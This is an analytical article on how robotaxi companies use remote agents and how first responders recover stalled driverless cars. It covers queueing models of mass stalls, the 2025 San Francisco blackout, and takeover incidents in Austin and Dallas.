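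In all five cases the car hit a stationary object. At 0.4 mph, a car moves less than 5 centimeters in a quarter of a second, so network delay is an unlikely cause of the Dallas collision, and the operator more probably misjudged the gap. A remote operator does not feel a wheel touch a curb or a tire sink into grass, and flat camera pictures make it hard to judge how close the car's corners are to an object. None of the published accounts mentions a lost connection, so the safeguard that Brettin and colleagues propose would probably not have prevented any of these collisions. A function in the car that limits its speed near obstacles, like the one Shi and colleagues describe, would have been more useful in the collisions with the fence and the barricade.

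The two crashes at 8 and 9 mph happened before Tesla described its "safety envelope" to Senator Markey, and the three since then were at 2 mph or less. Tesla may have tightened its limits or its training, but five cases are too few to tell. Its robotaxi crashes also usually happen at low speeds. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* later counted 43 reports, with a median speed of 1 mph just before the crash.

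Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the safety monitor was behind the wheel in the first two crashes. If so, a person at the controls with a clear view through the windshield asked someone on a video link to move the car. Driving it by hand would almost certainly have been better. A remote driver makes more sense when nobody is on board and a crew is far away.

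Electrek notes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, which is inevitable because companies do not file crash reports about takeovers that went well. To work out how often remote driving goes wrong, we would need the total number of takeovers, which Tesla does not disclose. The reports are also hard to search. Tesla redacted its descriptions until May 2026, and Houston was the first case in which it listed a remote driver in the operator type field, so a search of that field alone would miss both of the earlier Austin crashes.

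Even a complete count of collisions would not measure how long cars stayed in the way when nobody drove them remotely, or whom they held up.

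## Mass stalls: too many cars asking for help at once

A remote agent can free one stalled car in seconds, but when hundreds of cars need help within the same few minutes, most have to wait. Cars waiting in traffic block other cars, including some from their own fleet.

### How the queue builds up

Suppose a company has *n* agents on duty and each request takes an agent *s* minutes. Together they can clear *μ* = *n*/*s* requests a minute. While requests arrive at a rate *λ* well below *μ*, few cars wait long. If *λ* rises above *μ*, the backlog after *t* minutes (*B*) and the wait for a car that joins the queue at that moment (*W*) are

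$$B = (\lambda - \mu)\,t \qquad\qquad W = \frac{B}{\mu}$$

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty. If each request takes 30 seconds, they can handle about 140 a minute. If some event pushes requests up to 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a new request will wait more than four minutes for an answer. If requests then fall to 100 a minute, the agents reduce the backlog by 40 a minute and need another 15 minutes to clear it, so answers are slow for 25 minutes in total.

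The backlog eventually stops growing, because a waiting car does not reach another intersection and send another request. If the 200 requests a minute come from 3,000 cars that each need help once every 15 minutes, the backlog levels off at about 900 cars, with nearly a third of the fleet standing still.

Staffing for average demand gives little protection against a mass stall. On an ordinary day, cars request help for unrelated reasons, such as traffic cones in Phoenix or a delivery van in Austin. If a fleet averages 100 such requests a minute, the number stays between 80 and 120 in about 19 minutes out of 20, and 70 agents rarely fall behind. A company could run like this for a year and conclude that it had staff to spare, but ordinary days don't show how high demand will peak when a blackout makes hundreds of cars request help with the same problem at once. Because Waymo's agents serve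 all its cities, a blackout in one city could also slow answers in the others.

The waiting rule covers only one car, but in an overloaded queue each request also lengthens the wait for every car behind it. At 140 answers a minute, one more request delays each later car by 0.43 seconds. With 600 cars behind it, the request adds more than four minutes of waiting in total, so a request that is worth making when few cars need help may not be worth making in a blackout.

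### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday afternoon. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), PG&E said the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected. Traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it may go, then waits for an answer. Waymo says its software usually settles the question before an agent responds, but some cars at dark signals had to wait for the agent.

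The best account of the day is Waymo's (2026) written answer to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi rides. Three weeks earlier, the company's representative had refused to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

Waymo says its cars crossed dark intersections for several hours without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. it began calling some of them back, but only because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' confirmation requests rose far above their usual number, answers slowed down, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day. According to its blog post from the following week, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, it told the fleet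 to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. That is about two stops per car, though several reports misread the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. For the rest, Waymo told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that its roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two more.

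Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include ordinary traffic jams, so the number overstates how often a car was waiting for an agent. But the count treats a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one, and the company declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

The city's own records are incomplete because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter involved more than one car. In seven, Waymo cars blocked buses or trams, in one case for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers waited on hold with Waymo, and police and firefighters moved some of the cars themselves.

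Most of the 42 reports date from between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides but while its cars were still on the street. A car returning to the depot has to cross more dark intersections and may send more requests for help, which is probably why Waymo had its cars park first.

### Was it only a shortage of agents?

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that in the first days, several experts suspected the blackout had cut the mobile network and with it the link between the cars and the agents. Waymo's later explanation implies that the link worked but the agents could not keep up. Nobody outside the company has checked this.

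The company's figures don't quite fit a simple shortage of agents. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If half of those crossings fell in the worst hour and each produced a request, agents would have received 58 requests a minute. Handling them would have taken 29 agents at 30 seconds per request, or 116 at two minutes. Longer requests are plausible. A rider quoted by Transport Topics (2025) sat in a Waymo car that would not move and thought the car could not cope with the many people walking across the unlit intersection, a scene that an agent would also have needed time to understand. Cars may also have sent several requests for one crossing, or ordinary work from other cities may have kept many agents busy.

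Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has worked on standards for automated driving, suggests another cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He writes that robotaxi companies often have poor systems for sorting, queuing and assigning requests, and that this can cause "spiraling delays" well beyond what a lack of staff would produce. He labels this as speculation. Waymo could test it by publishing how many requests came in and how long each one waited, which Waymo left out of its answer to the commission.

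In this case, the human check made things worse. Waymo says it added the check out of caution in the early days of the service, when cars sent few requests and agents answered promptly. It also says its cars can confidently recognize a dark signal in most situations, so many of the cars standing at intersections were probably waiting for permission to do something they could have done safely without it. Confirming this would require knowing how often the agents said no, but Waymo has refused to say how often their answers change what a car does.

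Smith also thinks a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it just pauses in a live lane while it waits for remote help, in a way a human driver would not. Waymo can probably keep the level 4 label under SAE's current wording.

### When should Waymo have stopped the service?

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the jam an "operational management failure" and said that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. By Waymo's timeline, the trouble began at about 5 p.m., an hour before the company suspended service. By the city's timeline, it began earlier, since firefighters arriving at the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car in their way.

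According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company did not cancel trips at once because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had proved too optimistic. Those are fair reasons for finishing trips already under way, but they don't explain why Waymo kept accepting new riders for almost three hours after it had begun calling cars back to its depots. Each minute that a queue is overloaded adds to the wait of every car that asks for help later.

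### Fewer questions at dark signals

Waymo has since changed its software so that its cars ask for help less often. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights rise suddenly, and they can mark a region as blacked out and tell the cars. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" when they meet one, as Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

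An example with invented numbers shows why this change is sensible. Suppose that on a normal day one traffic signal in 1,000 is dark, and that a car mistakes one lit signal in 1,000 for a dark one, perhaps because of glare or a truck in the way. A signal that looks dark then has only about a 50 percent chance of being dark, and a human check is well worth the wait. In a blackout region where half of the signals are dark, that chance rises to about 99.9 percent, so asking the agent adds almost no information.

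The mark becomes dangerous if it stays in place after the power returns. The true chance drops back to about 50 percent, but the car still acts as if it were 99.9 percent. It stops, takes what it believes is its turn, and drives through a red light in front of traffic that has a green one. Power seldom returns everywhere at once. By the next day, PG&E had restored power to 110,000 customers while 21,000 still had none, so a region drawn on Saturday afternoon would have been wrong for most of its streets by Sunday.

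Police officers were also directing traffic at some intersections during the blackout, and an agent watching the video might notice an officer whom the software had missed. Waymo's announcements of the update include no test results on either problem. A cautious design would drop the check where everyone is visibly taking turns, and keep it where an officer may be present or where cross traffic flows without stopping, since that suggests the cross traffic has a green light.

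### Other streets full of stopped cars

A mass stall can result from a lost connection rather than a shortage of agents. On June 28, 2022, nearly 60 Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco lost contact with the company's servers for 90 minutes, and at least a dozen stalled at a single intersection, according to *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive*, a summary of reporting by Wired. Losses of contact had happened at least four times since that May. More agents would not have helped, because their answers could not have reached the cars.

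One Friday night in August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped on two narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach district. The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach* reports that Cruise blamed a music festival about four miles away for overloading the mobile network. KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023) reports that Cruise changed its explanation days later, saying that a pedestrian had deliberately obstructed one car, which stopped to wait for a remote advisor. More pedestrians then got in its way, and other Cruise cars queued up behind it. The jam lasted about 15 minutes.

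Cruise said that limited bandwidth had delayed its advisors' guidance to several cars, and that this delay and the festival crowds were why its field staff had to move some cars near the park. City supervisor Aaron Peskin replied that the remote staff could not reach the cars in time, whatever the reason. He was right that the result on the street was the same, but the two causes need different remedies, because a better network would not have moved a car blocked by a pedestrian.

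On March 31, 2026, cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, stalled in Wuhan, China. Police began receiving calls about blocked roads at 8:57 p.m. and sent out officers along with Apollo Go staff (Caixin Global, 2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected (The Express Tribune, 2026). In Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026), passengers say they were stranded for hours, and videos show other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars. Police reported no injuries.

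Police confirmed the stall, but its cause is unclear. They suspected a "system failure" and were still investigating the next day. The trade site EVMagz reported that customer service staff had mentioned network abnormalities, but that Baidu had given no official cause.

On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, in traffic after a fireworks show. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) mentions only about a dozen cars and lists crowds and unexpected road closures among the causes.

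In gridlock, an agent can answer at once and still have no free road to send the car down. The car's computers and sensors keep using electricity while it waits, and once the battery is empty, the agent can't get it moving. The car then blocks the lane until a tow truck arrives, even if the jam has cleared. Much of this is also true of human drivers, who sat in the same traffic. More than 100,000 people had come to the waterfront, according to Entrepreneur, and nobody has published an estimate of how much the robotaxis added to the jam. In a letter to the state, the mayor said that the cars had been struggling even before the fireworks began. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's cars had successfully served other large events, such as World Cup matches (*San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*, 2026).

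| Mass stall | Number of cars | Apparent cause | Would more agents have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, June 2022 (Cruise) | Nearly 60 | Lost connection to the company's servers | No |
| North Beach, August 2023 (Cruise) | About 10 | Pedestrians around the lead car, others queuing behind it | Probably not much |
| San Francisco, December 2025 (Waymo) | 829 in the area, 1,593 stops | Overloaded agents | Yes |
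| Wuhan, March 2026 (Baidu) | At least 100 | Suspected system failure | Unknown |
| Presidio, July 2026 (Waymo) | A dozen to several dozen | Gridlock, then empty batteries | Very little |

### More agents or fewer requests

Companies can shorten a backlog by adding agents, but the agents have to be there early. In the worked example, 100 agents would keep up with 200 requests a minute. If 50 extra agents log in after half an hour, 1,800 cars are already waiting, and the 120 agents now working need another 45 minutes to clear them. This is a worst case because it ignores the slowdown in new requests as more cars stand still. Jain told the supervisors that Waymo can raise the number of agents as demand grows, but his colleague could not say how many it had added for such surges. Cummings, the George Mason University researcher, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for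 large failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

A human driver in every car would remove the queue for help. Elon Musk boasted that the blackout had not affected Tesla's robotaxis, but those in San Francisco had drivers on board.

Cutting the number of requests works faster than adding staff. In the example, reducing requests from 200 a minute to 140 stops the backlog from growing, as adding 30 agents would, and a message to the whole fleet can make that reduction within seconds. The company could first stop accepting riders, then tell empty cars to park in the next free space and let occupied cars finish their trips. Curb space is limited, and some parked cars will need a crew later, but a parked car rarely blocks anyone. Waymo gave a similar order in December. The new alert should let it act sooner next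 time, if someone has decided in advance how many requests justify halting paid rides.

### Which car to free first

Smith noticed in pictures of the December jam that some robotaxis were blocking others. If ten robotaxis are stopped in one lane and all have asked for help, none can move until an agent helps the front car. If the line closes into a ring around a city block, with each car waiting for the next to move, no order of answers works until one car backs up or somebody drives one out.

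Agents can also reduce harm by first helping the cars that cause the most. Suppose that 100 of the 600 waiting cars are standing in intersections and the rest are out of the way. Handling requests in order of arrival would leave some of those 100 in the intersections for over four minutes. If the agents take the 100 first, they finish them in 43 seconds and delay each of the others by at most 43 seconds. Sorting requests this way requires the company's software to treat the cars as one system on a shared map, and Smith suspects that the industry's software tends to treat each car separately. SFCTA says that Waymo has set up a kind of triage for operational problems since the blackout, but gives no details.

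### If the network fails too

After the blackout, Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with "thousands of robotaxis blocking the road". That number was too high for San Francisco, where Waymo had about 1,000 cars at the time, but the comparison is fair. An earthquake could break the mobile network, close roads, cut power to depots and start fires while the city needed its streets for evacuation.

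Waymo says it has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call, and that it has trained 25,000 first responders. It calls the December outage a novel challenge for its fleet. Cummings is unconvinced, because California loses power "all the time". Two months before the blackout, a paper co-written by Matthew Wansley of the Cardozo School of Law proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to join simulated emergencies. Koopman suggests mock disasters at Waymo's test sites, with city officials present. A drill could include switching off the cars' network connection, which no company would do on a busy street.

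Waymo's new blackout update would not pass that test, since the company has to send it to the cars. But three dark signals in a row are already good evidence of a blackout, so a car could detect one without a message from the company. The fallback for a lost connection should also cover unanswered requests. Waymo's cars are supposed to reach a safe state by themselves when the link fails, but in December the link apparently worked, so the cars kept waiting for agents who were too busy to answer. With a time limit, a car that got no reply within a minute, for instance, would act as though the connection were gone, and either cross as at a four-way stop or pull over at the first clear stretch of curb.

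A fallback like this has to work on the street. Cruise said in 2023 that its cars would try to pull aside if they lost the network, yet a year earlier a dozen of them had stalled in one intersection. The time limit also needs an exception for collisions that may have involved a person. After such a collision, the car should stay where it is, however long the queue.

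## Taking the wheel of a stopped car: police, firefighters and roadside crews

When neither the software nor a remote agent can free a car, someone at the scene has to move it. The company must first release a robotaxi's controls, which otherwise do not respond to the person in the driver's seat.

### From the street to the driver's seat

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) covers its Jaguar I-PACE cars. While the automation is on, the gear selector, parking brake and start-stop button do nothing when a person uses them, so a police officer can't drive the car away until the automation is off.

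1. Reach a person at Waymo. The officer can call a toll-free hotline, scan the QR code beside either side mirror, or get in and press one of the disengage buttons on the steering wheel, which prompts staff to call the car. Sometimes staff have already called in.
2. Say who they are. A hotline caller also has to identify the car by its license plate or location, and staff may ask for proof of identity.
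3. Get the door open. Staff can unlock it remotely, and in an emergency the officer may break a window.
4. Ask staff to authorize manual mode. If the gear selector now works, the automation is off.
5. Drive the car away.

If the car won't drive, Waymo wants it moved on a flatbed truck, because towing it with its wheels on the road can cause serious damage. If nobody at Waymo answers in an emergency, responders may move it by any appropriate means, though this will probably damage the sensors.

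Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), which covers the Model Y, uses a different order. Responders first ask a Tesla representative to move the car remotely. If that fails, they can ask for the controls, but they must be in uniform and ready to show a badge to a camera on the pillar between the front and rear doors. They can also ask Tesla to put the car in neutral or in Tow Mode and push it a short distance. Lifting and towing come last. Nobody can drive the car after an airbag has gone off.

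In both companies' cars, opening a door keeps the automation from driving. This is useful after a crash, when the car must not move. But if the car is blocking a street, an officer who opens the door also stops it from clearing the way by itself, at least until the door is shut again. Tesla's staff must then review the incident before they can switch the automation back on.

Tesla also warns that a stopped car may still be driving itself. It advises responders to chock the wheels and "cage" the car by blocking it on every side with objects its cameras can see. Crews are unlikely to do this when an ambulance is waiting behind the car.

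### Where the minutes go

The total delay from the moment the car blocks the street is the sum of five steps:

$$T = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{connect}} + t_{\text{explain}} + t_{\text{authorize}} + t_{\text{move}}$$

Someone has to notice that the car will not move by itself, reach the company, explain the problem, get access to the controls and drive. Only the last step requires driving skill. If a taxi driver stops in the wrong place, a firefighter can just shout at them to move, so most of *T* exists because nobody is in the car.

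Company staff often try to get the software moving before they hand over the controls. If this attempt takes *x* seconds and works with probability *p*, and handing over and driving by hand takes *m* seconds, trying the software first saves time on average only if *x* < *pm*. For example, if the attempt takes 30 seconds and handing over and driving by hand takes 60, the software has to succeed more than half the time. Staff can reduce the time lost to a failed attempt by checking the officer's identity during the attempt.

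### Austin, March 2026

At 1:58 a.m. on March 1, 2026, the first emergency call came in from West Sixth Street in Austin, where a gunman had opened fire outside a bar. He killed three people and injured 15. About eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, EMS commander Roger Patterson told a council committee in April, according to the Austin Chronicle.

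In Fox News' *Waymo autonomous car blocks ambulance crew responding to deadly Austin mass shooting*, Waymo says the car was on its way to a rider, found the road blocked and began a U-turn. It says that when the ambulance appeared, the car "briefly yielded and was assisted by a nearby officer". The bystander video supports the U-turn, but "assisted" understates the officer's role. In CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, the car inches forward without clearing the way until the officer gets in and drives it off.

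Early reports were less clear about who moved the car. In The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian*, the officer talks to the company through the car's speakers and gets the company to move the car. Fox News published a picture of the officer getting in through the driver's door, and Axios later reported that he had scanned the QR code and driven the car himself. He may well have used both the phone and the speakers, since Waymo's staff can call into the car.

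The published timings also seem inconsistent because they come from different sources. *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (Texas Tribune and Natario, 2026) takes its timing from the footage, while *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) reports a rough estimate police gave at the April meeting.

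| Who gave the figure | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Start of the video to the officer's arrival | About 30 s |
| Axios | The officer contacting Waymo and getting into the seat | About 30 s |
| Axios | Switching off the automation and driving to a garage | Nearly 1 min |
| The Texas Tribune | Officer's arrival to a clear road | Within 1.5 min |
| Natario | The road being blocked | More than 1 min |
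| Police, in Texas Public Radio | The officer moving the car | "A few minutes" |
| Waymo, in Axios | The whole episode | Under 3 min |

The three stages in Axios add up to two minutes, the length of the video, and the last two add up to the Tribune's minute and a half. Waymo's longer figure leaves up to a minute for events before filming began. This is the fastest recovery with reliable timings among the published cases, and an officer was there within about a minute.

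The takeover came too late to help the ambulance in the video, which had already turned around to find another route, but it opened the street for later vehicles.

Officials say the blockage did not harm patients. EMS chief Robert Luckritz said crews reached the scene within 57 seconds and more than 20 units responded. The 57-second figure cannot apply to the blocked ambulance, which met the car about eight minutes after the first call. Luckritz's conclusion may still be right, because other crews were already treating the victims, but it would be easier to assess if the city published the length of the detour.

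A second blockage that night got much less attention. Four or five more Waymo cars stood at Sixth and Guadalupe in a corridor that firefighters had set up for ambulances, and ambulances backed up behind them. Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* puts this between 2:10 and 2:30 a.m. Police and firefighters waved at the cars for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff. According to the Chronicle, officials said that care did not suffer, but their statement concerned the first blockage, on Nueces Street. The second involved more ambulances and probably lasted longer.

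Remote help was the better option at Sixth and Guadalupe. To clear the corridor themselves, officers would have had to contact Waymo about each of the five cars and then drive them away one by one during a mass-casualty response.

### When cars ignore a waving officer

Waymo says in its guide that its cars respond to first responders' usual instructions, but officers report that they often don't. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told the April meeting that his department had seen the problem since July 2023, and that the cars are more likely to obey traffic lights than the officers overruling them. The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a research group, heard similar complaints from police in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

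The problem seems to have persisted through several years of software updates. AI Directory's *first responders say waymo robotaxis delays emergencies* summarizes a WIRED report on a private meeting between responders and federal regulators. At the meeting, San Francisco officials described "backsliding" after earlier improvements, and the fire chief said that Waymo cars now frequently block station exits.

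A car that misses a signal can also become an obstacle. In October 2025, a Waymo car entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurized water. Driving it off then could have damaged the hose the crew was relying on, so taking over quickly might not have been the right response.

Officers sometimes have to stop a self-driving car instead of getting it to move. On November 6, 2026, the California Highway Patrol was slowing traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris when a Waymo car tried to pass the patrol vehicles, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Officers steered their cars into its path until it stayed back. This required neither a phone call nor police authority, because the software reliably avoids hitting a vehicle in front of it, even when it has not correctly identified why the vehicle is there.

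A crew can get the problem noticed sooner by calling the company the first time the car ignores a hand signal, instead of waving at it through several light changes. Cities also expect companies to keep their other cars out of the area. In Austin, companies are supposed to set up a geofence, a virtual boundary their cars may not cross, with a radius of about 1,000 feet (300 meters) around a major emergency. On March 1 the boundary was much smaller, Patterson said. Tesla offers the same radius on request, for about an hour by default. A geofence keeps more cars from arriving, but somebody still has to deal with those already inside.

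### Dallas, May 2026

On May 28, 2026, a gas explosion wrecked an apartment building in the Oak Cliff neighborhood of Dallas and killed three people. As fire engines were arriving, Deputy Constable Jonathan Banda found an empty Waymo car stopped sideways in the street. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* describes his body-camera footage.

Banda told the car to go forward and reached in to grab the steering wheel, which had no effect. When he got through to a Waymo agent over the car's speakers, he said there was a fire around the corner and the car had to move. The agent asked for a second, then more than 30 seconds later said the system seemed to have an issue. The agent asked for Banda's agency and badge number only after he offered to drive the car himself. Banda protested, got in and pulled the car out of the street. The whole exchange took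 about three and a half minutes.

The agent tried the software before checking identity, so the failed attempt added a full 30 seconds to the delay. The agent could have asked for the badge number during the attempt without adding any time.

Waymo disputes that the car was in the way. It says the car was in the middle of a three-point turn and yielding to passing traffic when the officer approached, and that the street stayed clear and other vehicles passed unimpeded. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* describes the car as "partially blocking" the route. In it, Banda says he could hear sirens and that another engine was coming down the street with hoses when the agent released the car. Both accounts could be true, because a gap wide enough for a sedan may be too narrow for a fire engine. The footage therefore does not establish that an engine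 had to wait, but Banda had good reason to expect that one would.

If Waymo's version is right, Banda may have prolonged the stop. A yielding car will not complete its turn while a person stands next to it or leans in through the window, so it might have left within seconds if he had stayed on the sidewalk. However, the agent reported a problem with the system, which would be an odd way to describe a car that was only yielding to a pedestrian. The car's logs could settle this, but Waymo has published only its statement.

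A lack of training may also have played a part. In March, The Texas Tribune reported that Dallas was still working out how its emergency crews should handle driverless cars, while Waymo had already met with the police and fire departments in San Antonio. Banda first grabbed the wheel, as most people would, and one line of training would have taught him to press the button on it instead.

### A freeway fire and a hotel driveway

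In August 2025, a grass fire near Redwood City, California, closed part of Interstate 280, and the Highway Patrol directed drivers to turn around on the freeway. A Waymo car carrying a passenger could not turn around, and the company's remote staff could not get it out, so one of them called 911. According to TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*, the employee wanted officers to drive the car away and find transport for the passenger.

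Machine Herald's *Waymo Robotaxis Force First Responders Into Roadside Assistance Role* (2026), a machine-written summary of the TechCrunch investigation, reports that an officer spent about 30 minutes taking the car to a park-and-ride lot. The summary dates the Austin shooting a day late and mistakes the number of stops in the San Francisco blackout for a number of cars, so its other details deserve some caution. If the half hour is right, it measures how long the officer was busy, including the drive to the lot, rather than how long the car blocked anyone, so it isn't directly comparable to Austin's two minutes.

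TechCrunch points out that Waymo has its own roadside team. That is a fair complaint about who pays, but a weaker one about speed, because the officers were already there and a company crew would have had to reach the car through the same closed freeway. A person on the spot was clearly better than the software here. Turning back on a freeway is dangerous and normally illegal, and made sense only because police were controlling the traffic.

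More than a year later, Waymo temporarily stopped offering driverless freeway rides in all its markets. *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (Weaver, 2026) reports that two traffic incidents had led California regulators to step in. While it lasts, the suspension prevents the most awkward recoveries, in which someone has to walk up to a stopped car beside fast traffic.

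On September 14, 2026, a fire engine trying to pull into a hotel driveway in Austin met an empty Waymo car. A hotel guest filmed the encounter, which AutoSpies calls a "slow-motion standoff". The AutoSpies report gives no timings and no statement from the fire department or Waymo, so it is unclear how long each step of the delay took or whether a person or the software ended it. The case shows only that such encounters were still happening in Austin six months after the shooting.

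### Who is asking for the controls?

Dispatchers and officers resent the identity check because it comes when they are in the greatest hurry. The check exists because, without it, anyone could unlock the car by claiming to be a police officer, then steal it, drive off with a passenger inside or use it as a weapon.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 people who ask for the controls is an impostor, and that a 20-second check catches 80 percent of them. Genuine responders would then be delayed by nearly seven hours in total for every impostor stopped. The check may be worth that delay if most of it occurs on quiet streets and the impostor would have abducted somebody, but it is not if many of the delays hold up ambulances. Theft alone is a weak reason for the check, since a robotaxi is covered in cameras and the company knows where it is.

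The kind of check matters as much as how long it takes. A badge number spoken over a loudspeaker is weak evidence unless the agent can look it up, because anybody can recite a number. Tesla's method gives better evidence, though a costume could defeat it and smoke or darkness may obscure the picture. A Waymo agent who sees on live video someone in uniform next to a patrol car with flashing lights has stronger evidence than a badge number, and could release the car at once and record the number afterward.

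A company could also limit what people can do with a car according to how much it trusts them. Tesla's Tow Mode does something like this, perhaps by accident. It lets a person roll the car a short way, but above 5 mph (8 km/h) the mode cancels itself and the parking brake comes on. Nobody can drive off in a car limited this way, so staff could grant access after a very brief check. The company could likewise limit manual driving to walking pace, which would be enough to clear a lane, until staff have confirmed the officer's identity.

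Procedures also differ between companies. Tom Dwiggins, fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, told Bloomberg that a firefighter on a four-minute response is not going to look up which company's car is in the way and how to open it (TTNews, *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*). He wants all companies to use the same procedure. Waymo by itself has separate guides for the Jaguar and its newer Ojai, and says it has trained more than 35,000 responders in person at over 150 agencies. Putting the same button in the same place in every company's cars would probably help more than further training, since an officer may not encounter a stuck car until years after the course.

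### "Default roadside assistance"

At a hearing in San Francisco on March 2, 2026, the day after the Austin shooting, city officials complained about having to recover stopped self-driving cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, said responders were becoming a "default roadside assistance" for the cars, according to Futurism. During the December blackout, police at four or more intersections had to call Waymo, call a tow truck or move the company's stopped cars themselves.

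Carroll also said that one of her staff had spent nearly an hour on hold. TechCrunch reported that the wait was 53 minutes, on the line that Waymo reserves for first responders. That wait was longer than all five steps together took in Austin or Dallas. Because company staff have to authorize a takeover, an event that overwhelms the remote agents can also overwhelm the hotline, and an officer standing next to the car may then be unable to take over manually. Waymo's permission to move a car by any appropriate means is the only part of the procedure that doesn't depend on someone answering the call.

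Waymo's incident specialist replied that the company had trained 1,000 of the city's responders online. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said this sounded as though Waymo still expected responders to do the work and would just teach them to do it better. A spokesperson later said that responders had asked to be able to move the cars, and that Waymo does "not seek to make it the default". It wants the cars to leave the lane by themselves wherever possible.

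Responders would be worse off if they could not move stopped cars themselves, as incidents in Dallas and Austin showed. But asking for an emergency tool did not commit them to using it whenever the company's staff were busy. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who criticized Waymo's handling of the blackout, told Bloomberg that a company loses much of its incentive to act when somebody else is there to take responsibility. In his Stanford CIS commentary, he says responders in San Francisco and Austin are effectively subsidizing automated vehicles.

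It is hard to measure how much publicly funded time responders spend moving stopped self-driving cars. TechCrunch found at least six cases in which responders took control of Waymo cars and moved them during emergencies, including one at a crime scene in Atlanta and one at an intersection in Nashville. There may be more, because the reporters relied on public records, footage and interviews.

Austin's public log is larger, but it includes collisions, near misses and ignored police directions as well as stalls, and the city does not verify the reports independently. It held 230 reports about driverless cars in the week after the shooting and 248 by the end of April, going back to 2023. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* counts 172 reports about Waymo since July 2024, 58 of which (33.7 percent) the city deemed safety issues. The log would miss a stall that nobody reported, and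 it doesn't count how often an officer had to drive.

Emergency crews are also called to driverless cars for reasons unrelated to traffic. In Waymo's first nine months in Austin, the city recorded 99 calls about passengers who had fallen asleep and did not respond to the remote staff. If the remote agent cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3 percent of the passengers needed to go to the hospital. A human taxi driver would have woken the rest, but in a driverless car that job falls to an ambulance crew.

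### The company's own people

Waymo's roadside crews know the cars and do not have to prove their identity over the phone. Almost all of their delay is travel time. A crew 3 miles (5 km) away that averages 15 mph needs 12 minutes, and longer if the stalled cars have jammed the streets, as in December. If a fire engine is waiting, an officer already at the scene is therefore the better choice, even one who has never driven that model. If the car is only holding up ordinary traffic, the company should send its crew, because taking an officer off other work could delay help to someone else.

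Waymo says its own people retrieved nearly all the cars that needed retrieving during the blackout. The city's complaint is about the cars that had to be moved right away.

The cheapest recoveries require no driving. Passengers sometimes leave a door open, which prevents the car from leaving. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* describes tow-truck drivers who earn more than $20 through an app called Honk for closing a door. The car can also play a message asking passersby to close it for free.

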